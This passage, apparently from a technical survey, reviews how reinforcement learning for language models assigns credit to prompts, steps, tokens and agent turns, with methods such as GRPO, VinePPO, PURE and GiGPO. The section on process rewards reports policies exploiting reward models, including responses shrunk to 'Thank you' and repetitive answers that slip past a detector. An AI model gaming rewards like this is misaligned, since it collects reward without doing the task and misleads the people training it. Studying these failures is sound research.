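| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 51.2 and 56.8 | 48.6 and 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, programming | 37.7 and 61.0 | 35.8 and 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 67.4 and 72.8 | 63.6 and 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 and 8.2 | 26.7 and 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 and 8.0 | 29.7 and 43.1 |

On mathematics and programming, the models gained 5 to 11 points with 16 attempts and lost roughly 2 to 4 points with one. On the puzzles, where ordinary training had stalled, pass@8 training greatly improved both measures.

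The loss needs explaining, because for any one prompt the two goals agree. If the success rate is $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, and its gradient is

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

which is the ordinary gradient times a positive number. The change is in how much each prompt counts. For pass@8, a prompt with a 5% success rate gets a weight of 5.6 and one with a 50% success rate gets 0.06. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, show that this reweighting lowers pass@1 when learning the hard prompts makes the model worse at the others. The requests for approaches A and B are an extreme case. The policy cannot distinguish them, so every gain on B requests is a loss on A requests.

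They also observed the conflict during training. In five runs of pass@8 training on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The pass@1 and pass@8 gradients were slightly aligned at the start and increasingly opposed later.

Other experiments found little or no loss. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, trained models on logic puzzles, using a normalised form of the MaxPO credit. These are the overall percentages for one attempt and for $k$ attempts:

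| Training | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 and 10.1 | 10.9 and 21.6 |
| Single-attempt | 12.9 and 21.3 | 45.2 and 56.0 |
| Pass@k | 17.9 and 29.8 | 44.5 and 57.4 |
| Pass@k, then single-attempt | 30.8 and 40.6 | 46.8 and 57.9 |

The smaller model, which could solve few puzzles at first, did better on both measures with pass@k training. The larger model's single-attempt accuracy fell by 0.7 points, then rose by more than that in a second stage of ordinary training. The smaller model made a large but uneven gain in that second stage, with single-attempt accuracy rising from 14.0% to 96.9% on cryptography puzzles but falling from 14.1% to 10.6% on sequential ones. Some of the gain may come from training for longer.

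Walder and Karkhanis tried a similar schedule, training for pass@8 until step 1,500 and for single attempts after that. The final model did better than an ordinarily trained model when both were given several attempts, and about as well when both were given one.

These results suggest that pass@k training helps most when the model rarely succeeds, and that it tends to lower single-attempt accuracy somewhat when the model is already competent. If both pass@k and single-attempt accuracy matter, starting with pass@k training and finishing with ordinary training seems the safest choice. With either method, the model learns nothing from a group in which every response fails.

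Chen, Qin and colleagues attribute the gains to exploration, and their pass@k runs did keep the policy's choices more varied. Simply giving a positive reward to 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong answers instead lowered accuracy, more so at higher rates. But pass@k with a right-or-wrong reward does not itself favour a new solution over a familiar one, since both count equally. It preserves variety indirectly, by training less on prompts the model already solves and by rewarding hedging between approaches.

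### Rewarding variety directly

Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, include variety in the reward. They score a set of four trajectories by its average reward multiplied by the fraction of trajectories that are distinct, or by zero if all four are the same. Four successes by the same route therefore score 0, while three successes by one route and a failure by another score 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. All four trajectories receive the same credit, so the failed attempt can be reinforced for exploring.

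They tested this with small neural networks that follow instructions in simulated grids of rooms, counting two trajectories as distinct if they visited different rooms. Success rates, in percent, were:

| Task | Before training | REINFORCE | PPO | Set reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.2 | 80.2 |
| Pick up an object | 21.4 | 39.8 | 33.4 | 63.2 |
| Follow a sequence of instructions | 20.2 | 45.4 | 32.2 | 47.0 |
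| Hardest mixed tasks | 20.6 | 33.4 | 38.8 | 45.2 |

The advantage grew with more attempts on the hardest tasks. In a separate task of listing triangles in a memorised graph, the set reward produced more distinct and more novel triangles than PPO but slightly fewer valid ones. The method starts extra trajectories from intermediate states, so it suits environments that the software can reset.

For the same set reward, shared credit and leave-one-out credit have the same average gradient, because the score of the other trajectories is a valid baseline. The improvement from Hamid and colleagues' approach is therefore more likely to come from including variety in the reward than from sharing the credit equally, although they present shared credit as its defining feature.

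Chen, Liang and colleagues reward variety only among correct answers. An encoder turns each response into a vector, and the value of a set is

$$v(S)=\log\det(I+\eta L_S)$$

where $L_S$ holds the similarities between the correct responses and $\eta$ is a constant. Responses that point in different directions span a larger volume and so have a higher value. Their method, GCPO, computes each response's Shapley value and then divides the group's original total reward among the correct responses in proportion.

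Suppose $\eta=1$ and three responses are correct, two by the same method and one by an unrelated one. Their Shapley values are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.69. Dividing the total reward of 3 in proportion to these values gives 0.92, 0.92 and 1.16, so the unusual solution gets about a quarter more than each of the others. Unlike pass@k training, this division changes which correct answers the model learns to prefer on a given prompt.

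In experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, GCPO averaged 46.9% accuracy on five mathematics tests and GRPO averaged 39.3%. GCPO also scored higher at every number of attempts up to 64. This is the best evidence here that rewarding variety need not reduce single-attempt accuracy. However, the measure of variety is crude because it relies on a small sentence encoder, while responses could run to 8,192 tokens. It may partly reflect differences in wording instead of method.

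The choice between sharing rules seems to matter less than the choice of reward. In the example above, leave-one-out credit would have given 0.81, 0.81 and 1.38, favouring the unusual solution more strongly. When Chen, Liang and colleagues trained with leave-one-out credit instead of Shapley values, single-attempt accuracy fell from 49.0% to 48.2% and pass@16 from 66.5% to 64.1%, differences small enough to be noise. Computing the Shapley values took little time, and GCPO added under 4 seconds to an update of about 317 seconds. It computes the values exactly by enumerating subsets for groups of up to eight, and samples random orderings for larger groups.

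Ai and colleagues report larger differences when one response contains all the candidates, so later ones can take account of earlier ones. With an 8-billion-parameter model, replacing equal rewards for every candidate with Shapley credit raised the average rating of recommended films from 3.71 to 4.14 out of 5. On programming problems, the share solved by at least one candidate rose from 46.5% to 51.0%. A third rule, which rewarded only the best candidate and split the reward in a tie, reached 41.8%. When candidates simply pass or fail, splitting ties evenly gives the same relative credits as the Shapley value, so the 9-point gap between these two rules must come from the scale of the rewards or from chance.

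## Can credit be narrowed from a response to its steps and tokens?

Group comparison already gives steps their own credit when several responses begin the same way. Suppose four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the first two share an opening step. Subtracting the group mean of 0.25 gives the first response +0.75 and the others −0.25 each, so the shared step gets +0.75 in one response and −0.25 in the other. Both copies of the step contain the same tokens after the same text, so both credits adjust the same probabilities. Their average is +0.25, which is the step's success rate of 0.5 minus the group's rate of 0.25.

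Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, a paper presented at the ICML 2026 conference, prove this in general. If $S$ is the set of responses that share a step, the step's total credit under GRPO is

$$\sum_{i\in S}\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma}=|S|\,\frac{\bar R_S-\bar R}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar R_S$ is the mean reward of the responses in $S$, and $\bar R$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for the whole group. Training with outcome rewards is therefore equivalent to training with a process reward of $\bar R_S$ for each shared step. The proof assumes that every token in the group has equal weight, as in DAPO. Dividing by each response's length would give the copies of a shared step unequal weights. It also assumes one update per batch, so that clipping plays no part.

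The equivalence describes what GRPO already does and adds no information to the training signal. Its practical importance depends on how much text the responses share. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with groups of six responses, 99.8% of groups had some shared structure, but a group counted if a few of its responses shared even one token more than the whole group did. The shared portion grew during training as the model's responses became more alike.

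Sullivan and Koller seem to go too far when they say their results call into question the need to adapt GRPO to step-level rewards. A success rate estimated from two or three responses is very rough, and once a response has diverged from all the others, its remaining tokens all get the same credit. The sign error at token 700 would get its own credit only if another response matched the preceding text word for word.

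### Counting a shared step once

Sullivan and Koller see a flaw in the factor $|S|$, which multiplies a step's credit by the number of responses that contain it. In their example, three of six responses share an opening and score 1, 0 and 0, while the other three score 0.5 each. The opening averages 0.33 against a group mean of 0.42, so GRPO discourages it, and the factor triples the penalty, even though the best response starts with that opening. Their method, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of responses that share the token.

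The multiplication is not clearly a mistake, because an opening that the policy uses half the time affects the average reward more than one it uses a sixth of the time, and counting every copy reflects this. Dividing by the count gives rare openings extra weight, so λ-GRPO encourages exploration but no longer follows the gradient of the average reward. The division also leaves the opening's credit negative, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that it only lessens this part of the problem.

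The first test of λ-GRPO used a task designed to mislead the model. A small model chose left or right four times, and one path earned a reward of 1. Other paths that began the same way earned a negative reward, and the rest earned 0.7. λ-GRPO did better than GRPO in all six versions of the task. In one version, λ-GRPO took the best path 75% of the time by the end of training, while GRPO never took it.

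λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on mathematics tests with models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. The largest gain in average accuracy was 7.4 percentage points, with λ-GRPO at 55.8% and GRPO at 48.4%, but that GRPO run had lowered the model's accuracy from 51.8% before training. When training included a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the gain was smaller, with λ-GRPO at 57.4% and GRPO at 53.9%.

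### Restarting from the middle

Developers can also create shared openings deliberately. The state of a language model's task is just text, so software can feed an unfinished response back to the model and sample new endings. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, use this to replace PPO's critic. They sample $K$ continuations from the start of each step, usually nine, and take their average reward as the value of that point:

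$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k),\qquad \hat A_t=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

Here $\eta_k$ is a continuation from the state $s_t$, and every token in the step gets the advantage $\hat A_t$. Suppose five of nine continuations succeed from just before the sign error and two of nine succeed from just after it. The error then gets a credit of 2/9 − 5/9, or −0.33, close to the true −0.3. The estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.21, so another nine continuations from each point could give a rather different value. But the estimate is unbiased for any number of continuations, so the noise averages out over training.

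VinePPO samples about 90 extra continuations for a ten-step response and uses them only to estimate values. This made each round of training up to five times slower than PPO for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as slow for a 7-billion-parameter one. But with VinePPO, the smaller model matched PPO's best accuracy on competition mathematics in a ninth of the updates and a third of the time. The larger one needed about a third of the updates and two thirds of the time. Increasing $K$ from 1 to 3 to 9 improved accuracy and shortened the total training time.

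VinePPO also beat GRPO and RLOO on both mathematics datasets. Every method trained on 64 responses per question, but this count excludes the continuations that VinePPO sampled. The comparison therefore does not show whether GRPO could have caught up by using the same number of extra samples for larger groups.

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely changed the chance of success, so many of these continuations provide little information. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, therefore restart from only one point in a failed response. They prompt the model to divide its reasoning into separate thoughts. In their method, Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), the same model then reads a failed attempt and identifies the first incorrect thought. SRPO cuts the text just before that thought, samples four new endings,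 and compares them with one another as GRPO would. Unlike VinePPO, it trains on these endings, leaving the shared beginning out of the update. Four ordinary responses to the same prompt form a second group.

Their theory explains why the restart point should matter. A point is improvable if some next step there would be clearly better than what the policy usually does. If a fifth of the points the policy reaches are improvable, recognising them reduces the number of samples the bound requires by a factor of 25 and raises the guaranteed improvement per update by a factor of 2.5. The result covers one update of a simpler algorithm and assumes perfect recognition.

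The model often failed to recognize where it had gone wrong. On programming problems, the researchers compared its chosen restart points with the errors identified by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. About half the restarts came at or before the error Opus identified, and the rest came after it, which left the mistake in the text. At least one of the four new endings succeeded in 28.7% of the early restarts and 16.3% of the late ones.

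Even so, restarting from a chosen point worked better than restarting from a random one, which did about as well as GRPO. SRPO had the best score on seven of ten tests with a 14-billion-parameter model and on six of ten with a 7-billion-parameter one. On programming, it reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times faster, although training and evaluation used the same problems with different unit tests.

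The ten-test results are harder to interpret. The models trained on olympiad mathematics, but the larger model's score on held-out olympiad problems fell from 26.0% to 25.5% after SRPO. Its score rose from 65.8% to 80.6% on commonsense questions and from 26.6% to 45.5% on physics questions. Because the model did not improve on the task it trained on, these gains could reflect better handling of question formats as much as better reasoning.

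Restarts need tasks that the software can resume exactly. Zhang cites a 2026 result by Matteson that, even for plain text, feeding a prefix back to the model does not perfectly restore its internal state and can add noise to token credit.

### Training a model to score steps

A process reward model learns to score steps, so developers can collect labels once instead of sampling continuations throughout training. People originally provided the labels, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, generated them automatically. They had a language model continue each solution eight times from the end of every step, and labelled the step good if at least one continuation reached the right answer.

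This label identifies steps from which success is very unlikely, but it misses most errors that only lower the chance of success. After the sign error, the chance of success is still 0.2, so at least one of eight continuations would succeed 83% of the time, and the error would usually count as a good step. *Math-Shepherd* also defines a finer label, the share of continuations that succeed, but its experiments used the coarser label because it was easier to train on. A separate model wrote the continuations, so the labels depend on that model's chance of recovering from a mistake, which may differ from the policy's.

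Training with these scores still raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. Training with scores for whole solutions raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%, so scoring steps added about two points on each test.

The developers of DeepSeek-R1 tried process rewards and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons:

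1. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
2. It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
3. The policy learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining that model takes extra computation and complicates the process.

They found process rewards useful for choosing among finished responses and for guiding a search, but judged the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the computation. They report no measurements for this comparison and warn that their failure does not show that process rewards cannot work.

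Work published three months later traced much of the exploitation to how training turns step scores into credit. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, give an example from training in which three planning steps precede a flawed solution:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
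|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process reward | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Credit from summing | +2.54 | +1.57 | +0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Credit from their rule | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

Summing rewards the planning and penalises the solution, so the model learns to plan without solving anything. Their method, PURE, judges a response by its worst step instead. It first replaces each step reward $r_i$ with

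$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i$$

and then sums as usual. The weights favour the lowest rewards, more strongly as $T$ shrinks. The table uses $T=1$, while training used 0.1, which is close to taking the minimum. With an exact minimum, steps 1 to 7 would all get −0.70 and the last two would get nothing. PURE therefore gains stability partly by giving up fine distinctions, since everything up to the worst step gets nearly the same credit.

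On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed rewards collapsed after 25 updates, while training with the minimum rule remained stable for over 200. The minimum rule also reached the same accuracy on one mathematics test in about 30% as many updates as training with a verifier. But with process rewards alone, the policy began to exploit them around update 270. Some responses shrank to "Thank you" or to nothing, because the reward model reads from left to right and its score for a step doesn't reflect that no solution follows.

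Adding answer keys for a tenth of the problems largely prevented this exploitation. The best model trained with this combination averaged 53.3% on five tests, compared with 49.3% for process rewards alone and 48.3% for a verifier with all the answers. Nearly all of the advantage came from one 40-problem test, on which the combination scored 82.5% and the other two methods scored 60%. On the other four tests, the averages were 45.9%, 45.4% and 45.3%. The combination also beat the verifier on the other two base models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

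Training with a verifier can still fail. In another run with both kinds of reward, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues doubled the process rewards, and training collapsed within five updates after the verifier began accepting long, repetitive responses as correct. Penalising repetition did not help much, because the model produced forms of repetition that the detector missed.

The experiments by Samanta and colleagues bear on DeepSeek's first two objections. Their models marked out their own steps, and even unreliable judgements about errors were useful. Those judgements were used only to choose where to restart, and the reward came from checking the final answer, so the policy could not earn reward simply by making a step look good.

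### Weighting tokens by their effect on the answer

Attribution methods keep the outcome reward and estimate which tokens influenced the answer. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, replace one token at a time with a blank and measure how much the model's probabilities for its final answer change:

$$I_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{answer}}\,\big\|\,P_{\text{answer}}^{(t)}\big)$$

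The first distribution comes from the original text and the second from the text with token $t$ blanked out. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two are identical and grows as they differ more. The method rescales these scores within each response into weights, from 0 for the least influential token to 3 for the most influential, then adjusts the weights to average 1. Each token's credit is its weight times the response's GRPO advantage.

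This needs one extra pass through the model per token. The experiments limited responses to 1,024 tokens, and a 30,000-token solution would need 30,000 passes. A cheaper version adds a little noise to all the tokens' internal representations and estimates every token's influence from a single backward pass. With Qwen2.5-7B, the methods produced these averages on five mathematics tests, combining single-attempt and 32-attempt scores:

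| Credit within a response | Average score |
|---|---|
| Uniform (GRPO) | 51.3 |
| Random weights | 51.1 |
| More credit where the model was uncertain | 52.5 |
| Influence on the answer, cheap version | 53.2 |
| Influence on the answer, blanking tokens | 53.7 |

The control with random weights shows that uneven credit alone doesn't help. On a mathematics-specialised model of the same size, blanking tokens raised the average from 57.3 to 59.5.

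The researchers also checked whether the scores identify decisive tokens. In 500 responses, they replaced tokens with the model's second choice, let the model finish, and recorded whether a correct answer became wrong. Both versions found more of these decisive tokens than ranking tokens by uncertainty did.

However, the weights change the size of a token's credit but not its sign, so an influential mistake in a correct response still gets positive credit, and a sound, important deduction in a wrong response gets large negative credit. Blanking tokens can also understate their importance. If a solution states an intermediate result twice, removing either copy may leave the answer unchanged. Leave-one-out credit similarly gives nothing to either of two correct responses in the same group.

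The weights also change what training optimises. Each token's weight multiplies the baseline and depends on the sampled text, so the baseline no longer cancels out of the average gradient and biases it. The gains suggest that this bias was harmless or even helpful on short mathematics problems, but it might be harmful for longer responses.

### Splitting a reward model's score

When the reward comes from a reward model, its own scores can supply token credit. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply the reward model to every unfinished version of a response and credit each token with the change it causes:

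$$\tilde r_t=R(x,y_{\le t})-R(x,y_{\le t-1})$$

Suppose a user asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The reward model scores the prompt alone at 0.1, the prompt plus "Yes" at 0.6, and the complete response at 0.8. "Yes" then gets a credit of +0.5, and the other tokens share +0.2. The credits add up to the final score minus the prompt's score. A reward model already processes the whole response in one pass, so reading its score at each token takes little extra computation.

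If training credits each token with the sum of the rewards from that point on, everything between cancels, leaving

$$\sum_{u\ge t}\tilde r_u=R(x,y)-R(x,y_{\le t-1})$$

The score of the text before the token therefore acts as a baseline. It does not depend on the token, so the average gradient stays the same. RED can reduce noise if the reward model's score for unfinished text predicts the score of the complete response, as a critic's forecast would. But developers usually train reward models only on complete responses, so scores for unfinished text may not be predictive. A half-finished proof may score high or low for reasons unrelated to whether it will succeed.

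RED improved both PPO and RLOO on question answering with three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, as measured by reward scores and GPT-4's judgments. The gains were larger for PPO. An earlier method that divides the reward according to the reward model's attention weights did worse than plain PPO. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that attention does not capture how much each token contributed to the score.

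Preference data can also produce token credit without a separate reward model. *From r to Q\** (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) derives a token's reward from how much DPO training changes its log-probability relative to the starting model. If training raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the change is +0.69, and the reverse is −0.69. According to Sullivan and Koller, the paper proves that DPO can learn any token-level reward function in this form, given suitable training data. That condition matters because if a polite phrase appears in every preferred response, we cannot tell from the comparisons whether people liked the phrase or the content around it.

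Later work used similar ratios as process rewards during reinforcement learning. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues compared one such model, Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, with their own verifier-trained model from the same base. Eurus averaged 48.9% on the five mathematics tests, and their model averaged 48.3%. The method used to train Eurus also relies heavily on verified answers, and the training recipes differed, so these scores offer little evidence that token credit improved the results.

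SCAR, a 2025 method from Cao and colleagues, uses Shapley values to divide the reward model's score among the segments of a response. It averages each segment's contribution over every order in which the segments could be added, whereas RED uses only their order in the text. Suppose a response has two segments that score 0.5 and 0.6 alone and 0.8 together. RED gives the first 0.5 and the second 0.3. If the second were added first, they would get 0.2 and 0.6. SCAR averages the two orders, giving the segments 0.35 and 0.45.

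A response split into ten segments has 1,024 subsets to score, and splitting it into tokens would produce far more, so segments are more practical units. Most of these subsets are texts with pieces missing, whereas the reward model was trained on complete responses.

Averaging over orders can also mislead training. If $v$ is the reward model's score, the second segment's Shapley value is

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\big[v(1,2)+v(2)-v(1)\big]$$

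The first segment is already fixed when the model writes the second, so this credit favours the continuation that maximises $v(1,2)+v(2)$ instead of the complete response's score, $v(1,2)$. Suppose one continuation scores 0.9 alone but contradicts the opening, so the whole response scores 0.2. Another scores 0.2 alone but completes the response well, so the whole response scores 0.8. The first continuation produces a much worse response but gets more credit, because 0.2 + 0.9 is greater than 0.8 + 0.2. RED avoids this problem because it always scores a segment together with the text before it.

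## How is credit assigned across the turns of an agent's task?

In each turn of an agent's task, the model writes some reasoning and an action, such as a click or a search query, and software returns a result. Much of the trajectory is therefore text the model did not write. Training leaves those tokens out of the update, but they still affect the outcome. For example, a good search query may fail because a server timed out.

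Zhang puts typical tasks at 5 to 20 turns in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, tasks take 50 to 100 turns and up to a million tokens.

Restarting a mathematics solution from an intermediate step can give that step its own credit, but restarting is harder in agent tasks because feeding the earlier text back to the model does not cancel a purchase or bring back a web page that has since changed. The agent may also see only part of the state. As Zhang points out, an action that looks wrong in hindsight may have been the best choice given what the agent knew.

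### The echo trap

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small agents with GRPO and PPO, using one reward for each whole trajectory. A 0.5-billion-parameter model learned three simple tasks: a one-turn gambling choice called Bandit, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Frozen Lake, a walk across slippery ice. A 3-billion-parameter model learned WebShop. The agents had at most five turns.

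On Bandit and Sokoban, performance improved at first and then collapsed, while the WebShop runs did not collapse. In the runs that collapsed, the model began repeating fixed phrases instead of varying its reasoning, a failure that Wang and colleagues call the "echo trap". Training reinforces a pattern that happens to earn reward, the model repeats it, and the repetitive outputs become the next training data.

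The spread of rewards within groups often fell before training collapsed. In a Frozen Lake run with PPO, it dropped sharply at update 40, and the average reward collapsed at update 90. Training only on the prompts with the most varied rewards made collapse less likely or delayed it. In Frozen Lake, keeping three quarters of the data delayed the collapse from update 100 to 140, and keeping half prevented it. GRPO benefited less than PPO.

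Zhang attributes the echo trap to trajectory-level credit, which is too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones. The experiments only partly support this explanation. The Bandit task has a single turn, so there is no credit to divide between turns, and PPO's critic delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) examines a related failure, in which an agent's reasoning still varies from sample to sample but barely depends on the task. It attributes the failure to groups with nearly equal rewards, which provide little useful signal. The update then mostly follows the terms that keep the policy varied and close to its starting model, and these are the same for every task. How well the reasoning matched its own prompt correlated positively with final performance (+0.39), while the usual measure of variety correlated slightly negatively.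 Filtering out prompts with low reward variance helped too. Finer credit may therefore reduce these failures, but it doesn't address all their causes.

### Comparing actions taken in the same state

Agents attempting the same task often reach the same web page or room. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these coincidences to compare individual actions without sampling any extra trajectories. Their method, GiGPO, works as follows:

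1. Sample a group of trajectories from the same starting state and compute each one's usual group advantage.
2. Find every environment state that occurs more than once, whether in different trajectories or in the same one.
3. For each action taken in that state, add up the rewards that follow, multiplying each by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every turn of delay. This sum is the action's return.
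4. Subtract the mean return of all actions taken in that state, and optionally divide by their standard deviation.
5. Add the result to the trajectory's advantage.

The credit for an action $a_t$ in trajectory $i$ is therefore

$$A(a_t)=A^{\text{trajectory}}_i+\omega A^{\text{step}}(a_t)$$

where $\omega$ sets the weight of the step comparison and was 1 in the experiments.

Suppose three attempts at a shopping task reach the same page of search results, which lists a right item and a wrong one. The first attempt opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. The second opens the right item and buys it, and the third opens the wrong item and buys that. With $\gamma=0.9$ and no division by the standard deviation, the credits are:

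| Attempt and choice | Return | Step credit | Trajectory credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, wrong item | 0.73 | +0.10 | +0.33 | +0.43 |
| First, right item | 0.90 | +0.27 | +0.33 | +0.60 |
| Second, right item | 0.90 | +0.27 | +0.33 | +0.60 |
| Third, wrong item | 0 | −0.63 | −0.67 | −1.30 |

GRPO would give both clicks in the first attempt the same credit. GiGPO gives the wrong click less credit because that click delayed the purchase by two turns. The wrong click still gets positive credit in that attempt, but its average credit over the two attempts is −0.43.

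In ALFWorld, over 65% of the distinct states in a group occurred more than once, partly because untrained agents loop back to states they have already visited. Averaged over three training runs, GiGPO without division by the standard deviation succeeded on 86.1% of ALFWorld tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 72.8% for GRPO, and on 90.2% with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 77.6%. On WebShop, success rose from 56.8% to 67.4% with the smaller model and from 66.1% to 75.2% with the larger one. The comparisons added about half a second to a six-minute update.

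Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) found smaller gains from GiGPO in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, which tested newer models on ALFWorld, WebShop and questions that require searching Wikipedia. GiGPO averaged 55.5% and GRPO 54.1% with a 2-billion-parameter model, while both averaged about 60% with a 4-billion-parameter model. GiGPO reduces to GRPO when no state recurs, which is more likely in search tasks because small changes in a query bring back different documents.

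### Joining attempts into a map

GiGPO still scores an action by how its own trajectory ended. If an agent opens the right item and then buys it in the wrong colour, the correct click has a return of zero. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the outcome misrepresents individual steps. Early in ALFWorld training, about 22.0% of the steps in failed trajectories made progress, and 65.3% of the steps in successful ones did not.

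Their method, GraphGPO, merges a group's trajectories into one map. Each distinct state is a point, and each action is an arrow to the state that followed. The method then finds the shortest route from every state to the goal, even if that route combines parts of several attempts. An action leading to state $s'$ earns

$$R=\omega^{\,d(s')+c}$$

where $d(s')$ is the distance from $s'$ to the goal, $c$ is the cost of the action and $\omega$ is a discount between 0 and 1. GraphGPO compares this reward with those of the other actions taken from the same state, and adds the result to the trajectory's advantage.

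Suppose a successful agent goes to the bedroom, then the kitchen, and finishes two steps later. A second agent goes straight to the kitchen but then makes a mistake and fails. The kitchen is two steps from the goal, and the bedroom is three steps away. With $\omega=0.9$ and each action counted as one step, going to the kitchen earns 0.73 and going to the bedroom earns 0.66. The failed agent's first move therefore gets higher step credit than the successful agent's first move.

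Normalisation then turns these two rewards into +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a one-step detour count as much as a disastrous choice, just as it magnifies near-ties in a judge's scores. The map can also overestimate how good a state is, because it records the best route found in any attempt rather than the policy's usual chance of success from that state. In an environment with random events, one lucky attempt can make a poor state look close to the goal. The proof that shorter routes get more credit assumes a deterministic environment.

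### States that only look the same

Both methods rely on recognising when two states are the same. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an ALFWorld task with two visits to the same countertop, both with empty hands. Before one visit, the agent had already found and moved the target object, so different amounts of work remain even though the state summaries match.

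This mixing may harm GiGPO less than it seems to. If later visits succeed more often regardless of the agent's action, pooling them with earlier visits lowers the credit of every early action by about the same amount. Without division by the standard deviation, this shift adds noise but largely cancels out of the average gradient, as a baseline does. The harm is greater if a method turns the comparison into a preference between two actions, because an action that agents usually take late will look better than one they usually take early.

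Zhang and colleagues' method, MCGPO, does form such preferences, so it first matches decisions on both the state and the progress made so far, measured by a checklist of task requirements. If exact matches do not provide evidence for both actions, it tries a coarser description of the state. It splits the eight trajectories into two halves, takes pairs of actions from one half, and uses outcomes in the other half to decide which action was better. An extra loss term then raises the probability of the better action relative to the other, with more weight on larger differences and better-supported comparisons.

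MCGPO adds this term to GraphGPO. With models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, it raised success by 1.0 and 1.5 points on ALFWorld and by 1.1 and 0.5 points on WebShop. All four gains are smaller than the standard deviation across GraphGPO's three runs. WebShop gains were larger with two newer models, 4.0 points for the one with 4 billion parameters and 5.2 for the one with 8 billion. Matching on both state and progress gave a higher average than matching on either alone in all four settings tested. However, the WebShop checklist uses information from the program that scores purchases, and many real tasks would not provide such information.

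### Copying credit from a successful attempt

*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCPO, a method for finding useful steps in failed attempts without requiring identical states. SCPO uses the longest successful trajectory in the group as a reference. A small fixed language model scores how closely each step of a failed attempt, including its surroundings, resembles each step of the reference. A step from a failed attempt earns extra credit if the match is close enough and the matched reference step comes after all those already matched.

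Suppose the successful agent found a mug, washed it and put it in a cupboard. Another agent found and washed the mug but ran out of turns. SCPO can credit the second agent once for finding the mug and once for washing it, but not for washing it again. SCPO adds this credit to GiGPO's step comparison, but the trajectory as a whole still counts as a failure.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SCPO reached 93.7% on ALFWorld and 74.8% on WebShop, 7.0 and 9.8 points above GiGPO's published scores. The WebShop comparison uses the weaker of GiGPO's two versions, and the gap to the better one is 7.4 points. SCPO's advantage was smaller at 7 billion parameters.

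A step's resemblance to one in a successful trajectory is weak evidence that it is useful, since most steps in early successful trajectories make no progress. Choosing the longest successful trajectory may make this worse, because it probably contains the most detours. SCPO filters out invalid actions and actions that change nothing, but it may still reward a step in a failed trajectory for repeating a detour from a successful one.

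### Testing a judge's guess

Jung and colleagues' method, ProVer, uses an AI judge to choose which steps to examine and fresh attempts to decide their credit. It applies to groups of eight trajectories in which one to three succeed. The judge reads the shortest successful trajectory, searches the failures for a recurring problem, and proposes a segment of the success, up to four turns long, that avoided the problem. ProVer then restores the environment to its state just before the segment and runs eight new continuations, and does the same from just after the segment. As in VinePPO, the difference between the two success rates is the segment's estimated value.

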